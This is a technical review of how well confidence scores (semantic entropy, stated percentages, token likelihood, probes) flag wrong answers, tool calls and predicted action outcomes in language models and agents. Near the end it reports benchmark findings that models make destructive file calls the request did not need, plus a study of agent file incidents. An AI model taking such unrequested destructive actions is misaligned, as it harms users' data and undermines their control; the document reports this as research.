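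The other result behind the claim comes from Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 work on semantic entropy. They drew ten answers per question from six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on five sets of trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. The P(True) prompt listed the same ten answers, so counting them worked better than asking the model to judge them.

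The 2024 study did not compare semantic entropy with a stated percentage. The closest comparison was a smaller test on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, in which semantic entropy beat a baseline that asked the model whether each claim was likely to be true. The results are therefore good evidence that agreement detected errors better than token likelihood and P(True) in the models tested, but only weak evidence about how it compares with verbalized confidence. The researchers also noted that P(True) improved with model size and might become competitive in very capable models.

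### An AUROC of 0.999 that needs the answer key

Small models still state their confidence much as GPT-3.5 did. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, an open four-billion-parameter model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions and requested a confidence percentage with each answer. The model got 57.2% of the answers right and stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of them. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. If all the near-maximum answers had carried the same number, AUROC could not have exceeded 0.53, even if every lower number had gone to a wrong answer.

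The entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, which requires no extra call, reached 0.701, and a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations reached 0.805. The model therefore contained a good deal of information about its errors that its stated percentages did not reflect.

Other small open-weight models show the same problem. Cacioli's companion study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), found AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, with the ranking driven by the 3% to 13% of answers whose confidence was below the ceiling. Because the score is the same for nearly every input, a gate can do little with it.

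Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency over ten samples, but an agent apparently can't compute that score, so the result doesn't settle whether agreement detects errors better than verbalized confidence. To derive a confidence target for each training question, Cacioli drew ten responses and counted how many were correct, which requires the answer key. Cacioli uses the same count to explain the 0.999, noting that questions the model got right ten times out of ten were almost always right on any given attempt, and questions it got wrong ten times were almost always wrong. The figure therefore seems to measure how well the correctness of a model's answers to a question predicts the correctness of another answer to the same question. An agent that has not yet run the migration can only count how many samples match each other, because it doesn't know which are correct.

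The number of correct answers and the agreement among samples can differ widely. Of 2,000 questions set aside for training, the model got 729 wrong in all ten samples. Each of these scores 0 for correct answers, but its agreement could be as low as 0.1, if the ten wrong answers were all different, or as high as 1.0, if they were all the same. An agent relying on agreement would completely trust a wrong prediction that scored 1.0.

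Cacioli used the counts to train the model to state 95% confidence on questions it had always got right, 5% on those it had always got wrong, and values in between for the rest. The planned version left out every question whose most common answer was wrong, so the model trained almost entirely on high-confidence examples, and AUROC fell to 0.509. A second, unplanned version kept all the questions and reached 0.774 on new ones, which beat token entropy and required only one reply. But the model now stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%. The result is promising but not established, because it comes from one model and one training seed.

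### Equal numbers of samples from reasoning models

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, University of Tartu, 2026) compared agreement among samples with verbalized confidence. The researchers tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in other scientific and technical subjects, and six labelled humanities. Most questions were multiple-choice. For each question, they generated ten complete reasoning traces, each ending in an answer and a stated confidence. They then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of the ten and computed both scores from the same draw.

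Agreement was the share of samples that gave the majority answer, and verbalized confidence was the average confidence stated in those samples. With more than one sample, verbalized confidence therefore needs as many samples as agreement and also relies on a vote to decide which numbers to average. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. It has no one-sample column for agreement because a single sample always agrees with itself.

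| Tasks | Verbalized, 1 | Verbalized, 2 | Verbalized, 5 | Verbalized, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 5 | Agreement, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Science and technology (8) | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Humanities (6) | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| AIME only | 0.664 | 0.672 | 0.788 | 0.817 | 0.826 | 0.859 | 0.900 |
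| Law only | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.594 | 0.614 | 0.655 | 0.668 |

Verbalized confidence detects errors better than agreement in all three groups at every number of samples, though its lead narrows to one to three points by eight samples. A simple average of the two scores beats both. At eight samples, agreement does better on four of the 17 individual tasks. It leads by about eight points on AIME and seven on law, while its leads on physics and engineering are under one point and too small to mean much.

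AIME is a mathematics competition, and the set contains only 60 problems, so its scores are noisy. Including them raises agreement's mathematics average and narrows the gap with verbalized confidence. On the two larger mathematics sets alone, verbalized confidence averages 0.812 at eight samples and agreement 0.742, compared with 0.814 and 0.794 in the table. Agreement also does not outperform verbalized confidence on AIME for every model. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, verbalized confidence reached 0.952 and agreement 0.897. The prompt seems to matter too, since Del and colleagues found that a simpler request for confidence substantially improved verbalized confidence on AIME.

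The result for law is harder to dismiss because it rests on 1,101 questions. Stated confidence scores between 0.57 and 0.60 there and hardly improves with more samples, while agreement between just two samples scores higher. These models were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which focuses mainly on mathematics, so they may have had less chance to learn to recognize mistakes about law. The study did not test whether training caused the result.

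### Why the lead disappeared

Part of the reversal comes from how many samples each method gets. With the 2023 setup, which uses five samples for agreement and one reply for verbalized confidence, agreement still leads in mathematics, 0.761 to 0.713, and the two scores are within 0.01 of each other in the other groups. When verbalized confidence also gets five samples, it scores higher than agreement in every group.

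Results on GSM8K, which both teams used, show that the models have changed too. Between GPT-3.5 and the three reasoning models, the AUROC of a single stated confidence rose from 0.548 to 0.687, while that of agreement among five samples fell from 0.927 to 0.682. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed. Models now solve nearly all of these school problems, and the few remaining errors probably recur across samples.

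With very few samples, agreement is also a coarse score. Two samples either agree or disagree, so the majority share is either 1 or 0.5. For a score with only two values,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ is the share of correct predictions for which the two samples agree and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ the same share for wrong ones. Many correct predictions therefore tie with wrong ones, just as they do when a model writes only "trust" or "abstain". A stated percentage can take many values even in a single reply.

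Agreement scores become less coarse as samples are added, but Del and colleagues suggest that each extra sample may help less with a reasoning model, because the model can consider and reject several answers within one long trace. For example, if the migration agent uses a model that answers immediately, it might predict success in six samples and a constraint error in three, and comparing samples is the only way to see the disagreement. A reasoning model may raise the possibility of duplicate addresses in every trace, judge it unlikely every time, and predict success in all ten samples. That doubt can lower the model's stated confidence, but it doesn't reduce agreement among the samples.

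In a comparison of gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort with the same total number of tokens, agreement was a markedly weaker error signal at high effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions, while verbalized confidence remained strong. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the reasoning traces contain the missing doubts.

A more direct measurement comes from Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Agreement can expose an error only if wrong samples tend to differ, so Althoubi measured how often they coincide. If a problem has $n$ wrong samples, and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the probability that two randomly drawn wrong samples match is

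$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose the migration succeeds. Then four of the ten predictions in the earlier example were wrong. Three of those predicted a constraint error and one predicted a timeout, so $C = (3 \times 2)/(4 \times 3) = 0.5$.

Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's $C$ rose from 0.379 to 0.509, and the number of distinct answers it produced fell from 522 to 339. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems when Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. This is evidence against the explanation that wrong answers coincide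 more often only because the errors that survive reasoning are a different, harder kind.

This brings the agreement scores of wrong answers closer to those of right ones, but it is less certain that it explains the Tartu results. Althoubi mainly studied how concentration affects majority voting and found no clear overall loss there, because reasoning also cut from 0.369 to 0.136 the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right.

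In the extreme case, every sample repeats the same error. Tan and colleagues, as cited by Althoubi, drew fifteen samples per question and separated these errors from the rest. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.882 for errors where the samples differed and 0.461, worse than chance, for errors where they all agreed. A single AUROC for agreement therefore depends heavily on the proportion of each kind of error in the test.

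Models without reasoning training can also produce samples that agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, which are not reasoning models, on graduate-level science questions and AIME problems. Agreement always correlated positively with whether the majority answer was right, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, the largest model's samples reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its samples agreed more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its answers were no more accurate.

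The runs came from 53 participants in a graduate course who wrote their own prompts and did not log model versions. In a smaller repeat that used fixed versions and a single prompt, the larger model again had higher agreement but the same accuracy. Ding also compared agreement, verbalized confidence and P(True) on 50 of the science questions. None clearly performed best, and with so few questions, only a very large difference would have been convincing.

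### What does a stated confidence reflect?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that the percentage a model states is something other than a rounded version of its token probabilities, so asking for it may be useful even when those probabilities are available. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a larger model related to the one in Cacioli's study, and intervened on its internal activations as it rated answers to trivia questions.

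The model evaluates its answer at the line break immediately after it, then retrieves that evaluation when it has to state a confidence. In one experiment, the researchers took the activations at that line break from a low-confidence answer and inserted them after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. In another, they blocked the position where the model writes its confidence from accessing the question and answer, which had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant position.

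Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the value stored there as a judgement of how well the answer fits the question. That value still predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. The main experiments suppressed any reasoning before the rating, so an agent that asks for a bare number after its prediction probably gets this already stored value and shouldn't count it as a second check.

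In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

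If a model estimates its chance of being right and abstains below some cutoff, the estimate will predict abstention very well, even if it predicts correctness only moderately. To test whether this explains the gap, Kumaran removed the part of the four non-reasoning models' stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). Those models' stated confidence seems to partly reflect how ready they are to stand by an answer, separate from the evidence for it.

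In the same four models, token probabilities calibrated on separate questions tracked correctness more closely than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. The questions were multiple choice, so the score came from the probabilities of the options when the model chose. This advantage disappeared in reasoning models, where stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make. Althoubi found a reversal within a single model, the smaller Qwen3, where a higher answer probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong ones when it was on. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, the reasoning trace has usually pushed that answer's probability close to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

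The link between confidence and commitment doesn't mean that a model will hold back when the stakes are high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer would earn one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer a loss of $\lambda$ points. Answering pays on average only if the probability of being right is at least

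$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and neither the stated confidence nor the rate of abstention changed much. The two results are compatible. A model can be more inclined to abstain on the questions where it states less confidence, yet fail to move its cutoff when mistakes become more expensive.

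So the software should apply the cutoff, not the model. On a set of very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, applying a cutoff in software to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence raised its average score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087. The same method improved the scores of all ten models, but they all stayed below zero, the score for never answering. The stated confidences were useful for ranking but too high to use as probabilities.

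### From answers to outcomes

Some of these findings apply to outcome predictions without any new experiment. Agreement between two samples can take only two values, whatever the samples predict, and if stated confidence is always 95%, no threshold can separate likely errors from other predictions. Plotting the confidence that the agent's own model states for a few hundred actions would help in choosing between the scores. If nearly all the values are the same, the Gemma results are a better guide than the Tartu ones.

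Agreement may not outperform verbalized confidence on outcome predictions. It detects errors when wrong predictions differ from one another, and outcome labels may leave them no room to differ. If a migration can only succeed or fail, all wrong samples for it are identical and $C$ is 1 by definition. Agreement then shows only how evenly the samples split between the two outcomes. This may help explain why agreement's largest wins, on GSM8K in 2023 and AIME in 2026, came on problems with many possible numerical answers. The law questions were multiple-choice, however, so this can't be the full explanation. Using more detailed outcome labels, or having the agent predict an error message, would give wrong predictions more room to differ.

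Missing evidence could make both scores less reliable. If the agent hasn't seen the customer records, its samples may all agree on the same wrong prediction, but it can at least state lower confidence because nobody has checked the table for duplicates. However, if stated confidence mainly reflects how well a prediction fits the prompt, it will be high when the agent predicts success for any tidy script. The results on commitment raise a further concern specific to agents. If readiness to give an answer extends to readiness to act, stated confidence will tend to be high for the actions the agent is about to take, whether or not they are right.

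An agent has an advantage over a system that answers trivia because it learns the outcome when it runs an action, so its logs gradually accumulate the correct answers that Cacioli needed. Developers can use these logs as labels to train a model to state a confidence that varies, as long as they also keep the actions it predicted wrongly. They still can't get the 0.999 from the logs before running a new migration.

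## Which score best identifies wrong tool calls?

Token likelihood, the probability a model assigns to its own tokens, identifies wrong tool calls about as well as disagreement among ten samples, or better, and it needs no extra calls to the model. In the question-answering tests by Farquhar and colleagues, sampling worked better than token likelihood. The difference seems to come from the format of tool calls, which leaves a model few choices, so its samples rarely disagree even when the call is wrong.

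### Eight models on the Berkeley leaderboard

Ye and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and Apple, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test in which a model reads a request and some function definitions and has to write the right call. For each request, they judged one answer generated at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and computed the entropies from ten further samples at temperature 1. They left out answers that software could not parse, 3.4% on average, because such a call cannot run and so cannot do harm.

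The 1,000 answerable requests differ in how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it has to make. Another 240 requests are impossible to satisfy with the functions provided, so the right response is to make no call. For example, one asks for the area of a triangle when the only function computes body mass index. Because a correct refusal contains no call to score, the researchers kept only those impossible requests for which a model made a call, which left between 37 and 215 per model.

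The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight models. Semantic entropy here groups samples only if their text is identical.

| Requests | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean | Least likely token | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, one call | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Several functions, one call | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
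| One function, several calls | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Several functions, several calls | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| All answerable requests | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| One function, one call, plus impossible requests | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| All requests | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The sum of log-probabilities ranks first in every row but one, usually by a small margin. On answerable requests, the margin could be due to chance: the median difference across models between the sum and the best version of semantic entropy tested was 0.021 (p = 0.31). The evidence is stronger on the set that combines the simplest requests with impossible ones, where the sum beat semantic entropy for all eight models, with a median difference of 0.061 (p = 0.008).

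The mean does worse on all the answerable requests combined than on any of the four kinds alone. Requests that need several calls are harder, so their outputs are wrong most often, but those outputs are also longer and contain more routine tokens, which probably raises their mean. An agent that applies one threshold to requests of different sizes should therefore use the sum rather than the mean.

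P(True) did worse than semantic entropy on the answerable requests, even though its prompt listed all ten samples. It was also hard to interpret as a probability. Calls with a P(True) near 0.2 were right about 75% of the time, those near 0.5 about 63%, and those near 0.8 about 90%. Because accuracy didn't rise steadily with the score, rescaling can't fix this without changing the order of the scores. The models were small, and P(True) tends to improve with model size. Ye and colleagues did not ask the models to state a percentage, so their results don't show how verbalized confidence compares on the same calls.

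A score with an AUROC in the high 0.70s is useful but misses many errors. On the hardest answerable requests, refusing the 30% of calls with the lowest likelihood scores (adapted as described below) raised accuracy from 79% on all calls to 86% on the remaining ones. Out of 100 requests, this would stop about 11 of the 21 wrong calls, along with about 19 right ones.

### Why do the samples repeat the mistake?

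One error by Qwen2.5-7B shows how sampling can fail. The request involved wars and economic events in France between 1800 and 1900, and the market value of two sculptures by Auguste Rodin, *The Thinker* and *The Kiss*. In the last of its three calls, the model gave the sculpture and the artist correctly but added `year=1882`, an argument the function does not have.

The model gave almost every token a probability close to 1. Fewer than five were noticeably uncertain, including "year", but the next most likely token there was much less likely, so all the samples contained the same spurious argument. They differed only in trivial ways, such as whether a list opened with a single or double quotation mark. Sampling agreement would give this wrong call full confidence, while the sum of log-probabilities falls a little at "year".

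The average token probability in function calls is 0.97 because the function definitions in the prompt determine most of the names and the syntax determines most of the punctuation. This also leaves little room for samples to differ.

A small calculation shows what this does to a sampling score. Suppose that two calls each have one uncertain token, with a probability of 0.95 in a wrong call and 0.99 in a right one. The likelihood score ranks the right call higher. Ten samples all agree with probability

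$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

respectively, so in 54% of cases both calls get an entropy of zero and tie. The models in this study wrote their calls without a reasoning trace first. Under that condition, as with a single outcome token, sampling only estimates a probability that one reply already provides.

A higher temperature makes samples disagree more often when the model is slightly uncertain. If each uncertain token has one alternative, a temperature of 1.5 turns the 0.95 into 0.88 and the 0.99 into 0.96, and both calls get unanimous samples only 17% of the time. When Ye and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5, still with ten samples, the AUROC of their best semantic entropy on all answerable requests rose from 0.74 to 0.78. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the AUROC by 0.05. Drawing 30 samples at temperature 1 instead of ten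 added 0.03, and 40 samples added nothing more. With either the higher temperature or the 30 samples, semantic entropy matches or slightly exceeds the sum of log-probabilities on answerable requests.

The researchers changed one setting at a time, so combining a high temperature with 30 samples might improve results further. But 30 samples require roughly thirty times as much generated text, for a gain of a point or two over a score that needs no extra text. On the sets with impossible requests, semantic entropy still scored 0.02 to 0.07 below the likelihood scores with either change.

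Ye and colleagues expect likelihood to keep its advantage in multi-turn agents, because the advantage comes from the constrained format. This is less certain for reasoning models. If a model has already settled on `year=1882` in its reasoning trace, the slight dip in likelihood that exposed the error could disappear, though samples with separate traces might still disagree.

### Syntax trees and the tokens that matter

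Both kinds of score improve when they ignore differences in form that don't affect the call. For sampling, this means grouping the calls by their syntax tree, the structure that a parser extracts from code. Suppose the migration agent samples these two calls:

- `migrate(database="customers", dry_run=True)`
- `migrate(dry_run=True, database="customers")`

The two calls are written differently, but their trees contain the same function with the same two arguments, so the software groups them together. It puts a call with `dry_run=False` in another group, which is correct because that call changes the live table. However, if `dry_run` is true by default, the software separates a call that omits it from one that sets `dry_run=True`, even though both do the same thing.

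Grouping calls by syntax tree raised semantic entropy's average AUROC on eight of the ten sets of requests tested. On all answerable requests, it rose from 0.72 to 0.74. The entailment checks used in question answering test whether one sentence implies another, which is the wrong test for code. With one model, they gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for exact text matching. Once the calls were grouped, the choice of formula made little difference, as the majority share did as well as entropy or slightly worse on every set.

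The likelihood score can leave out tokens that the syntax dictates. Ye and colleagues keep those that determine

- whether the model makes a call at all, and how many calls it makes
- which function it calls
- which arguments it includes, and how many
- what values it gives them.

They drop tokens such as equals signs and the later pieces of a function name, which follow almost automatically from the first piece. In the Rodin example, they keep "year" and drop the token that opens a list. A short set of rules sorts the tokens using the call's syntax, so no labelled examples are needed, though each call format needs its own rules.

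The average AUROC on all answerable requests rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the model-by-model comparison showed no consistent improvement on any set. Calibration improved more clearly, with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error falling from 0.147 to 0.091 on the same requests. The sum had been underconfident because it multiplies many probabilities slightly below 1, and dropping tokens removes some of these factors.

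AUROC also does not show one advantage of sampling. It measures the whole ranking of calls, while a gate that refuses only the most doubtful calls depends on just that end of the ranking. The researchers therefore measured how much each method reduced errors as it refused up to 30% of calls, as a fraction of the reduction a perfect score would achieve. On all answerable requests, the plain sum achieved 0.40, semantic entropy with syntax trees 0.43, and the sum over meaningful tokens 0.44. An agent that has only the plain sum may therefore do slightly better with samples if it refuses few calls.

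### Calls in the middle of a task

Each leaderboard request is independent of the others, but an agent usually makes a call after reading the results of earlier ones. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) compared scores on AgentDojo, a set of multi-step tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software, in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* They tested three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and counted a step as correct only if its calls matched the reference in number, order, function and arguments.

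On tasks without an attack, token likelihood again had higher AUROCs than sampling agreement. The mean log-probability of the call's tokens had AUROCs of 0.723, 0.796 and 0.729 for the three models, compared with 0.650, 0.704 and 0.677 for agreement among four outputs, with 303 to 337 steps per model. The paper does not test whether this particular difference is significant, and the set-up put sampling at a disadvantage. Four outputs allow only four levels of agreement, and three of the outputs were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Ye and colleagues had found that fewer samples and lower temperatures both hurt performance.

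The comparison also leaves out missing calls. Across all the study's conditions, the models made no call in 311 of 4,147 steps where the reference required one. A missing call has no tokens, so a score based on the call's tokens can't be computed. Samples can still disagree about whether to make a call, and Bhandari and Lingthep's agreement score includes "no call" as an option. If the migration agent fails to make a backup, only the sampling score could flag the error.

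Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, instead trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize wrong calls from a model's internal activations. From 18 models on the Berkeley leaderboard, they kept those that were right more than 80% of the time. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.80 for most of these models, and it was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. The errors included plausible but wrong argument values. A confidence score matters most for these errors because ordinary software can reject an unknown argument such as `year` but would accept the name of the wrong customer.

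Bhandari and Lingthep's probes did worse than likelihood, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70 on ordinary tasks. These probes used only last-layer activations from before the model began the call. Yeats and colleagues used activations from the end of the call and found that middle to late layers worked best. These differences, along with the harder tasks, may explain part of the gap. *MICE for CATs* (2025) trains a classifier on how closely the outputs of a model's intermediate layers resemble its final call, and reports better decisions about when to make a call. All such methods require access to the model's internals and calls already labelled right or wrong.

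### Stated confidence after a search or a script

The evidence on verbalized confidence concerns the final answers models give after using a tool, so it does not directly show whether a stated percentage can identify a wrong call. *SMARTCAL* (2024) gave an early reason for doubt when it found that a model tended to state the same confidence, such as 80%, whenever it used a search tool.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the kind of tool makes a difference. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, in three set-ups: without a tool, with prompt instructions for using one, and after reinforcement learning to use one. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so lower is better.

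| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty script often produces an error message, while a search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. Searching may itself raise the model's confidence. The retrieved text also tends to share words with the question, which can make it look like evidence.

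This seems plausible, but the experiment always paired search with factual questions and code with mathematics, so some of the contrast could come from the subject rather than the tool. The model also used code badly when it was only prompted to do so, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.4% to 48.6%. Its lower confidence there may reflect failed scripts more than good judgement.

The model trained to use code was still poorly calibrated, stating a confidence of about 0.87 to 0.89 on its wrong answers. On AIME 2024, where it got 18.2% right, its expected calibration error was 0.692, higher than the search-trained model's 0.528 on Natural Questions. Its stated confidence on AIME 2024 ranked answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.489), and the search-trained model's AUROC was only 0.600. On the easier MATH-500, the code-trained model had a calibration error of 0.151 and an AUROC of 0.622.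 Adding a calibration reward to the training reduced the calibration errors, but they stayed above 0.5 on both AIME sets.

The migration agent could search the database's documentation for advice on uniqueness constraints or run a query that counts duplicate addresses. The query gives a definite result for this table, while the search will probably return a page that looks relevant but describes tables in general. A jump in the agent's stated confidence after reading that page therefore deserves little weight.

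### Adding the tool's uncertainty

A tool can be unreliable even when the model calls it correctly and reports its output faithfully. Lin and colleagues point out that this noise comes from outside the model, so introspection on the model cannot estimate it. *Tools in the Loop* gives a way to count it. A model reads a prompt $x$ and writes a tool call $a$, the tool returns a result $z$, and the model uses the result to write an answer $y$. The joint probability is

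$$p(y, z, a \mid x) = p(y \mid z, x)\; p(z \mid a)\; p(a \mid x).$$

The uncertainty of the answer is then

$$H(y \mid x) = H(y \mid z, x) + H(z \mid a) + H(a \mid x) - H(z \mid y, a) - H(a \mid x, y).$$

The first three terms are the uncertainty in writing the answer, in the tool's result and in the call. The last two subtract the uncertainty about the result and the call that would remain once the answer is known, because it does not affect the answer.

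The subtracted terms are very hard to compute. They nearly take care of themselves, however, if the answer depends strongly on the tool. In that case the answer reveals the result, so $H(z \mid y, a)$ is close to zero. The answer also adds little to what the prompt already implies about the call, so the two terms for the call roughly cancel. This leaves

$$H(y \mid x) \approx H(y \mid z, x) + H(z \mid a),$$

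and semantic entropy can replace the first term.

Suppose the migration agent uses a classifier to check whether a customer table contains duplicates. The classifier gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" 0.3, so it returns "no", and the model repeats that answer in all ten samples. The entropy of the samples is 0 and the classifier's entropy is 0.61 nats, so the total is 0.61 nats. A score based only on the samples would include none of this uncertainty.

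The experiments tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions that required a classifier, such as which of two people would want a certain iris. The classifier picked a class at random half the time and usually gave the right one otherwise. With Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.615 for the semantic entropy of the final answer, 0.806 for the tool's entropy and 0.845 for their sum. On questions about diabetes treatment, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.663, 0.642 and 0.791. The simplified sum also beat the full formula, because the terms that the full formula subtracts were too noisy when estimated from 30 examples.

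The gain isn't universal. With Mistral on the diabetes questions, the sum reached 0.782 and the tool's entropy alone 0.781, so the samples added almost nothing. The improvements were smaller when the tool was a document search, and for Mistral the answer's entropy alone (0.711) slightly beat every sum. The tests used only 120 questions for each classifier and 150 for the document search.

The framework also assumes the tool's entropy is known. A classifier can output its probabilities, but a database or a payment service usually returns one result with no indication of what else might have happened. If the model confidently writes a wrong call, for example by giving the classifier the wrong table, both terms can be low even though the answer is wrong.

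### A correct call can still do damage

Comparing a call with a reference leaves out what happens when the call runs. The leaderboard's newer multi-turn tests run the calls and check the state of a simulated service at the end of each turn. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found in *CAREFUL-Bench* that these tests do not check how a model reached that state. A model that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same score as one that leaves it alone. When they also required models to avoid destructive calls that the request did not need, the leading model's score fell by 14.5 points.

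The models had little help in foreseeing such effects, because none of the 128 function descriptions in those tests mentions that a call deletes something, sends a message or spends money. To find out what the functions do, Kovalenko and Redchych had to run each one and compare the service before and after. They classed 24 functions as destructive, but their human and AI annotators disagreed about some cases, such as whether overwriting a file counts as deleting data.

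Software can also alter a call before it reaches its target. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, the command-line tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Token probabilities can't reflect these changes because they happen after the model has written the call.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a tool call will do to a filesystem.

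## How well do the scores work when a model predicts what an action will do?

Models predict the results of actions more accurately when they are more confident, whether the score comes from token likelihood or from verbalized confidence. The evidence is more limited than for question answering or tool calls. Three studies of coding and machine-learning agents each tested one kind of score on a different kind of prediction, so they can't show which score detects errors best. They do show that the score often applies to a narrower event than the outcome the agent needs to predict, which is less of a problem for trivia questions.

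### The first token of a predicted run

MLE-World predicts what a machine-learning program will print, and its confidence comes from a single token. Ko and colleagues added 82 tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each error class in their logs, including "no error". The model writes one of these before anything else. Its confidence is the probability of the most likely class,

$$p_{\max}(x) = \max_{c}\, p(c \mid x),$$

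where $x$ is the program and the context that the model reads with it. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.62 to a run without errors, 0.25 to a `ValueError`, 0.08 to a timeout and 0.05 to everything else. It then predicts a clean run with a confidence of 0.62.

This design avoids two weaknesses of likelihood scores. The score covers only one token, so the length of the predicted log can't affect it. The model also writes this token without reasoning first, so no earlier text can inflate its probability, as reasoning did in the models that Welch and colleagues tested.

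To test the score, Ko and colleagues sorted 1,700 held-out programs into five equal groups by confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence for the error class, the terminal output and the validation score. The first token therefore carries some information about parts of the prediction that the model hasn't written yet.

The table shows how often the model predicted the right class and how often it predicted the right terminal output, broken down by what the program did.

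| What happened | Programs | Right class | Right terminal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 525 | 95.6% | 86.8% |
| Any crash | 1,094 | 83.7% | 76.0% |
| `SyntaxError` | 161 | 100.0% | 90.1% |
| `ValueError` | 230 | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| Timeout or interruption | 81 | 61.7% | 46.1% |
| All programs | 1,700 | 86.4% | 77.9% |

A predicted crash log counts as right if a judge model classifies it as pointing to the same repair as the real log. For clean runs, the predicted main result has to be within 15% of the real one. The judge model's labels matched human labels on 96.7% of 120 test cases.

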